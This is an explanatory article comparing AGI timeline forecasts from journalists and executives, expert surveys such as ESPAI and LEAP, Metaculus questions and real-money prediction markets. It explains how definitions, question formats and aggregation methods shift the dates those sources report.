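# AGI timelines in the media compared with expert surveys and forecasting markets

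## What an AGI timeline is and who publishes them

An AGI timeline is a belief about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though almost everyone who gives a date defines it slightly differently. Timelines come from company executives, journalists, AI researchers, hobbyist and professional forecasters, and people betting money on the question. Over roughly the past twenty years, their dates have differed by years, and often by decades.

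In October 2026, for example, the investor Nathan Benaich, who writes the annual State of AI Report, published nine predictions for the next twelve months in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The entire ninth prediction is "AGI 2027." Earlier that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that a large panel of AI experts had given a median of 2050 for a milestone of the same name.

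The dates are 23 years apart and are different kinds of statement. The panelists gave probabilities for when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Benaich gave a headline year, meaning a single year for AGI, usually with no probability and often with no definition.

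Even if everyone roughly knows what AGI means, a prediction about it can be hard to grade. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked which of the nine predictions anyone could grade a year later, and rated only the AGI one ungradable. The other eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard adopting a rule on who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase. Benaich does grade old predictions, and definite thresholds make those grades meaningful. One 2025 prediction was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents' checkouts, and that spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, but the evidence established neither number, so the State of AI Report scorecard lists it as a miss.

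Lee also suggests that leaving AGI undefined might be more honest, because people disagree about what it is and the choice of definition largely determines the predicted date. This defence seems too generous, since a reader who doesn't know what Benaich means by AGI can't tell whether Benaich and the expert panel disagree.

### What counts as AGI

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, treat AGI as a set of related thresholds. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be able to do most economically valuable work. Some forecasters set a higher threshold, requiring AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Another group of researchers used tests from human psychology to score AI against a well-educated adult across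 ten cognitive domains, which put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences, typically an economic or social change as large as the Industrial Revolution, rather than by its capabilities.

Surveys of researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they don't all define it the same way. In one early survey it meant machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. More recent surveys set a much harder test, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Differences in definition can shift forecasts by decades. In 2023 researchers gave a median of 2047 for HLMI in this stricter sense and 2116 for the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

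A timeline also depends on what has to happen to the system once it exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy. The gaps can be long. After American factories began adopting electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads much faster than electric motors, so the comparison is rough, but the distinction still holds. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

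### Who gives the dates

Journalists often publish AGI dates, but they are mostly relaying someone else's prediction. A wrong date has few consequences for them because the person they quoted made the mistake. In a typical case, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that the Google DeepMind co-founder expected human-level AI in two to three years. Explainers come out less often and include more of their authors' own judgement. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, the presenter reviews seven pieces of evidence from the year and gives his own updated timeline.

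Executives give timelines whenever an interviewer asks or their company has something to publish. They lose some credibility if a date proves wrong, but an early date may help them raise money in the meantime. *The Economist*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, suspected that people make some of the grandest claims with "at least one eye on marketing". Executives' forecasts are still worth considering because company leaders also have the best view of the next generation of systems, as *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out. Some of these forecasts are also specific. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027, which *2025 in AI predictions* reproduces, listed the required abilities, including intellectual capabilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, but gave no probability.

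AI researchers mostly give their timelines in surveys, which are repeated every year or every several years. An individual who is badly wrong loses nothing, because the headline figures pool everyone's answers. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at top AI venues.

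The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy and surveys them every month. When the same people answer again, a change in the median is more likely to mean that they changed their minds than that different people responded. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they set up the panel because public arguments about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

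LEAP also questions superforecasters, people with an outstanding measured record on mostly geopolitical questions that resolve in months or a few years. They know how to put numbers on uncertainty, but few of them are AI specialists, and whether their skill carries over to AGI is an open question. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the same institute, scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 near-term questions that were asked in 2022 and had resolved by mid-2025. Overall the two groups did about equally well.

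On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it at any time, and they lose points for a bad forecast. Metaculus combines the entries into one community forecast, and its main AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so prices move whenever somebody trades, and traders who are wrong lose their stake. Writers often use "prediction market" for both (Sarma and colleagues do at times), but nobody buys or sells anything on Metaculus. Both need a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, so whoever writes the question has to define AGI as something checkable, which will usually be narrower than what an executive has in mind.

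### A forecast is a probability for each year

Most people who have thought about AGI don't believe in a single date. They think some years are more likely than others, and a proper forecast spreads probability over all of them. Here is an invented forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, who has some milestone in mind:

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has happened |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
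| 2030 | 25% |
| 2035 | 40% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2060 | 70% |
| 2100 | 85% |

Her 25% date is 2030, meaning she thinks there is a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by then. Her median date is 2040, by which she puts the chance at 50%. She gives a 15% chance that it happens after 2100 or never.

Her median, 2040, is the year when the odds that the milestone has arrived pass even, which is easy to confuse with the year she thinks most likely. Her total rises by ten percentage points between 2035 and 2040, so she gives 2040 itself only about a 2% chance. Her most likely individual years are 2029 and 2030, at about 7.5% each. The same distinction applies to *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario's date was its authors' mode (the single most likely outcome) and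 that their median was later.

The wording of a question can also shift the median. Suppose a survey asks our forecaster to assume that the milestone will happen before 2100, and then to say when. She puts the chance of that at 85%, so her median becomes the year by which she gives the milestone a 42.5% chance of having happened, rather than 50%. This moves her answer from 2040 to 2037. The LEAP median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so their median without the assumption would be later than 2050.

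Surveying a group adds a step, because someone has to combine the individual forecasts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the survey with the easier definition of HLMI, asked AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 2040 figure is a median of medians, meaning that half of the respondents put their own even-odds year earlier and half later. The average of the same 50% answers was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very distant years raise the average a lot. Surveys usually lead with medians for this reason. ESPAI's published results involve more processing. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that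 both steps require judgement.

One news story may report that AGI could come by 2030 and another that the median expert expects it in 2047, and both can be true, even of the same experts on the same day. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the median estimate gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and, as 80,000 Hours reports, a 25% chance by the early 2030s. The chance by 2030 was therefore a bit lower than 25%, but nowhere near zero.

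The word "could" doesn't specify a probability. A speaker quoted as saying AGI could arrive by 2030 may mean a 20% chance, which is consistent with the researchers' estimates, or a 50% chance, which is 17 years earlier than their median. It helps to have both the 25% date and the median, because someone preparing for an early arrival should probably care more about the 25% date, while someone who wants to know what researchers consider more likely than not needs the median.

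### Calendar years and years away

Some people give a calendar year for AGI. Others, especially in interviews, say how many years away it is, so readers need to know when they spoke to compare their forecasts. Hassabis said two to three years in 2026, which means 2028 or 2029. The headline on Kanchwala's story gives only "Within Three Years", so someone who finds it in a search a year later could place the forecast a year too late.

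The two measures can even move in opposite directions. A forecaster whose median stays at 2033 will be seven years from it in 2026 and three years from it in 2030, and could truthfully say that AGI looks much closer without having learned anything new. According to 80,000 Hours, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away to five over four years. The passage of time accounts for only four years of that 45-year drop, and the other 41 reflect a huge change of opinion.

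In February 2026 the Metaculus median was 2033, two years later than it had been about a year before. Because a year had passed in the meantime, the forecast time remaining grew by only about one year, from roughly six years to roughly seven.

Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in historical predictions, in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. They caution that the finding rests on a limited dataset. If the finding is right, a forecast of "twenty years" may reflect how people answer such questions more than it reflects the state of AI. Seeing the pattern requires recording both the year of each forecast and the date it implies.

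A usable AGI date needs a threshold, a probability and the day on which the forecast was made. Many published dates lack at least one of these, which explains some of the difference between sources. How much difference remains when all three match? When AI does something years earlier than many observers expected, who changes their dates first, and does the news reach everyone else? Some forecasts can already be checked, so whose have been closer to what happened? The hardest question is why people who can see the same AI systems publish such different dates.

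## How surveys of AI researchers produce a date

The 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI is the year in which the average of 1,714 curves crosses 50%. AI Impacts fitted each curve to three pairs of years and probabilities from one researcher. Several choices in this process could have moved the date by a decade or more. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 69 years.

### From invitations to an average curve

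For AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, and her team looked for contact details for everyone who had published in the previous year at one of five big AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. They wrote to the roughly 20,000 people whose details they found, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and used payments, an advance notice and many reminders to increase responses. They also had test respondents talk aloud while taking the survey to learn how people understood the questions.

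Respondents follow random paths through the survey, so each sees only some of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which is why 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and only 774 for full automation of labour. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour both require machines to be better and cheaper than people, at every task for HLMI and in every occupation for full automation. For both, respondents are told to ignore anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A researcher who gives 2047 for HLMI could therefore still expect most people to have jobs in 2050.

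Each respondent gets one of two question formats and keeps it throughout. In the fixed-probabilities format, people say how many years until the chance of the milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for full automation). Both formats give AI Impacts three points per person.

Three points don't say what somebody thinks about all the other years, so the analysts fit a curve through them. They use a gamma distribution, which starts from zero at the time of the survey and has a long tail stretching into the distant future. Suppose a respondent gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the waiting times t₁, t₂ and t₃, and F(t) is the curve's probability that the milestone arrives within t years. The software looks for the gamma curve that makes

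(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two of the points but usually not through all three.

The analysts then average the curves year by year, so the combined chance of HLMI by 2035 is the mean of everyone's chance by 2035. The headline date is the year in which the combined chance reaches 50%. People usually call this date the median, but it doesn't split the researchers into an earlier half and a later half, as the 2040 date in Müller and Bostrom's survey did. A minority who give high chances can strongly influence the early part of the combined curve. If five researchers put the chance by 2035 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 62%, the average is 20%, although three of them say 5% or less.

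### The results from 2016 to 2024

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and some writers still use that figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains in a footnote that small changes to the code and data cleaning later shifted the date by a year.

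The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The second shift looks like a real change of opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions were nearly identical, so a change of wording can't explain it. The 2023 survey added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML, the only two covered in 2022, but researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest. The shift was also statistically significant (p = .0001) among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

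The 10% date for HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. Dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys shifted by an average of only one year. Perhaps researchers had come to expect a shorter gap between AI doing those tasks and AI doing every task.

The forecast date for full automation of labour has changed far more, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier. Forecasts that change this much in both directions are weak evidence about the 22nd century.

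The 2024 wave had 1,580 respondents. The title of AI Impacts' report on it, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the dates moved earlier again. The much-quoted 2047 dates from October 2023, so it is not a reliable guide to what researchers think now.

### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people and for machines doing every occupation were 69 years apart. They were more than sixty years apart in both earlier waves too. The two dates ought to be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

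AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people who got the occupations question weren't a more sceptical group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without settling on one. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about occupations may have allowed for such disruption. Before giving a date for all jobs, they also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation look harder. Respondents may also have associated "occupation", but not "task", with physical work, or thought about when employers would replace people, despite the instruction not to.

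The jobs respondents named are weak evidence against the explanation based on physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Many AI researchers apparently thought that jobs similar to their own would be among the last to be automated.

AI Impacts also had a rough check on which date was more plausible. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This favours the HLMI date only modestly, because the projection ignores any acceleration and reaching human level in one area of AI is much less than doing everything.

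### Years and probabilities

The expected wait for HLMI was twice as long in one question format as in the other, although both ask about the same belief and should give the same answer. People who answered in the fixed-probabilities format reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while those who answered in the fixed-years format reached it after 34, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two formats with equal weights.

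The raw answers, tabulated by Adamczewski, show the inconsistency more clearly. Asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, respondents gave a median answer of 20 years, but asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, they gave a median of 30%. The gap was larger for full automation, where one group's median answer put the 50% point 70 years away and the other group's gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

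In every ESPAI wave that AI Impacts has analysed this way, asking about fixed years produced later dates than asking about fixed probabilities. The survey team doesn't know which format is more accurate. The difference between formats doesn't explain the big shift in 2023, because even the later of that year's two answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022. Müller and Bostrom asked only about fixed probabilities, so their results are more comparable with ESPAI's 2040 than with its 2047.

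### What a reanalysis changes

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers using a different method. The table gives the years in which the combined chance reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

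(His figure for full automation under the original method, 2110, is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from Adamczewski's decision to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of the same question and pool the answers with equal weight. When he keeps them separate, his methods give nearly the same 50% dates as the original methods.

His main argument for pooling is that readers will remember a single number whatever the survey team does, and that they tend to pick the earlier one. He looked at 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI, and one gave both, though this is a tiny sample. He also points out that the survey team already pools the two question formats, so it can hardly object to pooling in principle.

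However, the 2073 date pools answers to two questions and doesn't answer either one. If respondents asked about occupations were thinking about adoption, or about disasters, then the date mixes forecasts of different things. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in this step. The 2073 date is probably more useful for showing how much the 2047 date depends on wording than as a better forecast.

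For each year, he also takes the median of the researchers' probabilities instead of the average. The five imaginary researchers above would then have a combined chance of 5% by 2035 instead of 20%. On the real data, the median gives later dates at the low end of the curve and earlier ones at the high end. He rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low", and chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Averaging the years would not give a usable date, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years.

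More than 15% of the gamma curves fitted very badly. One respondent gave a 10% chance that a milestone would take more than 150 years, and the fitted curve reduced this to 0.02%. But the combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through all three points.

The most valuable part of his work shows how widely researchers disagree. In the pooled data, a quarter of researchers put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Even for 2103, the middle half of the answers runs from 25% to 100%. The narrow band around the average curve in the original paper's charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

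Some of this spread comes from the framing effects, and Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. Researchers may not realise how wide the spread is. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they thought their views on the timing of HLMI differed from a typical colleague's, 44% answered "not much".

### Who replies, and what they know

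The survey had a response rate of 15%, so the people who answered could easily differ from those who didn't. One reader, commenting on Grace's (2024) summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

AI Impacts replies that the response rate is typical or better for a survey of this kind. The median response rate in an analysis of 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%, and a recent survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way got 4%. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety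 specialists can't have made up much of the sample. Respondents who had given the subject little thought also gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster as everyone else, 5%.

These are good answers to the reader's objection about risk, but a sample can be representative on risk without being representative on dates. The evidence on dates is weaker. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents but were only 84% as likely as average to reply, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

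Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may also contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do. Better response rates wouldn't fix that if optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that AI researchers are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the relevant non-technical factors. AI Impacts argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future of AI, since rushing or regulating a technology already implies a guess. It adds that the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than decision-makers' unstated ones, and recommends treating the survey numbers as rough estimates. This seems right, but the framing effects suggest the estimates are very rough. If the waiting time doubles when the format changes, many respondents probably didn't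 have a settled view before they took the survey.

### The LEAP panel

Each ESPAI wave surveys people who have published recently, so comparing two waves doesn't show which individuals changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) partly addressed this by recontacting participants from an earlier study for a survey in late 2019. Its milestone was easier than ESPAI's, because it required machines to do "every or almost every" task that people can do now and set no condition on cost.

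LEAP has surveyed the same people since it began. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and Murphy and colleagues also survey the general public. The monthly waves cover different subjects, such as robotics, security or the economy, so most questions don't recur for some time. The institute first repeated a question from Wave 1 in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

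That question used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These figures cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

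For the AGI question in Wave 8, panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happens. The institute can therefore ask the panel whether AGI has arrived instead of having to decide for itself. The forecast date is the date of the agreement, which could come some time after the system itself.

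The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming agreement before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, but the superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures by that 80% removes the assumption and gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the 50% mark at roughly 2057. This is an approximation, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

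Even LEAP's 2050 date is surprisingly late next to ESPAI's 2047. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and tolerates some failures and higher costs, none of which HLMI allows, and the LEAP experts had seen two and a half more years of progress. But LEAP also requires a commercial product, performance above the 90th percentile of professionals and the panel's agreement, and it surveys a wider mix of people. Readers can't tell from the published medians how much each difference matters.

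The definition is also somewhat loose. A footnote to the institute's summary describes a commercial system that beats "the top human performance", rather than the 90th percentile, at nearly all work that isn't physical. Beating the best person is harder, so a journalist who relied on the footnote would attach the date to the wrong threshold.

According to *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, the average expert answering an earlier LEAP question saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. A reader objected that this misreported the responses. The question had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would end up describing progress as rapid, which isn't the probability of rapid progress. If every panelist were sure the share would be 23%, they would all answer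 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not describe progress as rapid. The AGI question in Wave 8 is less open to this misreading because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

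## How forecasting platforms and prediction markets produce a date

In early December 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 15 April 2030. About 1,900 people had entered forecasts for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The question requires an AI system to pass for human in a two-hour conversation, do well on two sets of test problems and assemble a model Ferrari. The LEAP experts' median was twenty years later, but they were forecasting a different event.

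### From individual forecasts to a community date

A Metaculus forecaster draws a probability curve over future dates, which can combine up to five bell-shaped curves, so Metaculus doesn't have to reconstruct her beliefs from three points, as AI Impacts does with its respondents. Metaculus describes its community prediction as a median of these forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It is meant to respond when many people change their minds but barely move when one person enters an extreme forecast. A forecast stands until its owner updates or withdraws it, so the 1,900 may include people who last looked at the question years ago. Forecasts from bots don't count by default.

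Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = ln(p)

If she gave 80% to an event that happens, she scores −0.22, and if she gave it 20%, she scores −1.61. For a date, the height of her curve on the day the event happens replaces p. Under this rule, she scores best on average by entering what she believes. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, which rescales the scores so that a 50% forecast earns zero, someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points from entering 80% and about 21 from entering 90%.

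The scores give people very little reason to forecast AGI, however. Metaculus averages each score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts zero for any time left after an early resolution. Its easier AGI question, on "weakly general" AI, opened in January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. On questions of this type, the best possible score is 183 and the median is 14. If the question resolves in September 2027, 4% of the period will have passed, so someone who had forecast perfectly since the first day would score just under 8 points, and someone who had done so since December 2026 would score less than one.

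Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists other motives, including cash prizes in tournaments, a desire to be right, and enjoyment. Enjoyment and curiosity probably explain most of the activity on the AGI questions.

### The two AGI questions

Both questions require a "single unified software system" to meet four conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
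| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance test | Solve 90% of interview-level problems from the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
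| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all its rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

For the main question, "unified" means that the system could, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress while building the car. This rules out four specialised programs behind one interface. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates a system that does everything required, when a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it could, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. The date that counts is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the decision comes later.

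The conditions of the Metaculus question have changed slightly. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market of the same title that copies an older version, which required a 90% average on the exam and at least 75% on every subject. By February 2026 the 75% minimum had been removed, according to a stored copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The Manifold market is supposed to follow the Metaculus criteria, so its traders could disagree about which version applies if a system averages 90% but scores below 75% on one subject.

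These are the latest readings, with the dates by which the community gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance:

| Question | Date of reading | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Late October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| First general AI system | Late October 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| First general AI system | Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | – |

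In February 2026, the forecast on the main question had been 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The median therefore moved about three years earlier during the year, with seven months of that shift coming between late October and early December. The exact days come from the arithmetic and mean little. In October, the middle half of the probability still covered more than eight years.

In Metaculus's October reading, the 25% date for weakly general AI was about a month in the past. Some forecasters may think a system already released will turn out to qualify, while others may not have updated their forecasts.

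Whether such a system already exists is hard to settle. In February 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met every condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But Mollick credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, and the question requires a single system to meet every condition. The SAT condition also allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, a limit that a model trained on much of the internet has probably exceeded. The Turing test condition is hard to judge too, because it refers to a prize whose status was so unclear that a 2021 Metaculus question on when an AI would win its silver medal resolved as "Ambiguous".

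### Too strict and too lax

80,000 Hours argues that the main question is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI. A system that could do every remote job in the economy would not qualify if it couldn't assemble the model car. 80,000 Hours also considers the question too lax because it doesn't require a system to work independently for a long time or produce a new scientific idea, so AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

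The strictness of the Metaculus question probably mattered more by late 2026. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't count towards resolving the question, which requires a system that can assemble a model Ferrari from small plastic parts. The median may now depend largely on when robots become dexterous and when somebody chooses to run a demanding Turing test. Developers can skip the demonstration by credibly stating that their system can meet the requirements, but they may not care enough about the model car task to do so.

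Traders in Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that satisfies the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI. But the market had only seven traders, and its creator will resolve it by personal judgement.

The 2030 date is best read as a forecast of when AI will pass these four tests. AI might be able to take over office work sooner, because that work needs no robot, or later, because it needs much more persistence than the tests measure. The Metaculus forecast doesn't show how far these two effects cancel out.

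### Contracts that pay on an announcement

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people usually read a price of 44 cents as a 44% chance that it will. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

A real-money exchange needs an event that it can verify without a long argument, and most real-money AGI contracts depend on a company saying that it has AGI. The crypto wallet Solflare lists two such contracts from Kalshi. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and *When will any company achieve AGI?* accepts an announcement from any company, public or private.

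| Who announces AGI | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (prices in April 2026) | 15% | 26% | – | 44% | – |
| Any company (prices in June 2026) | – | – | 64% | 71% | 73% |

These prices are forecasts of company announcements. A company might announce AGI early for the publicity, or build it and avoid the word. Under the rule for any company, an announcement must explicitly say that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and "AGI-level" doesn't qualify. An explicit claim from a much weaker company could therefore trigger a full payout when a more cautious statement from a leading laboratory would not. Part of the 64% is presumably the chance that a company claims AGI before achieving it.

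The prices for any company also follow a strange pattern. They imply a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, then add seven points for 2029 and only two for 2030. If no company had announced AGI by the end of 2029, the implied chance of an announcement in 2030 would be just 7% (2 out of the remaining 29). This is probably because too few people were trading the later contracts to bring their prices into line. It is hard to think of a view of AI progress that would justify such a sudden loss of confidence.

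Contracts that depend on a company's announcement also favour people who know what it is about to say. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, a newsletter piece for The Information, Drew describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Insider bets could make a price more accurate shortly before an announcement, but they wouldn't help much with a date years away.

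### Why a price is not quite a probability

Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI within three years, and it trades at 15 cents. A sceptic who thinks the chance is 5% could bet against it by buying the opposite contract, No, for 85 cents. She expects to get back 95 cents after three years, a return of about 3.8% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, she does better by leaving her money in the bank, so she doesn't bet and the price stays at 15 cents.

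More generally, let p be a trader's probability, r the yearly interest rate and T the number of years until the contract pays. Buying Yes makes sense for this trader only if its price is below

p / (1 + r)ᵀ

and buying No makes sense only if the price of Yes is above

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

For the sceptic these limits are 4.4 and 15.5 cents. Even if every trader agreed with her, nobody would have a reason to move a price that was anywhere between them. For a trader who puts the chance at 50%, the limits are 44 and 56 cents, so the distortion is proportionally largest for events that people think unlikely. It shrinks if the exchange pays interest on the money in open bets.

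The example assumes that both sides get paid at the end. In a real announcement contract, people who bet on Yes can collect as soon as the announcement comes, while those who bet on No usually wait until the deadline. This makes No a little less attractive. AGI might also change what the winnings are worth. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon after AGI has little reason to buy Yes, however likely she thinks AGI is.

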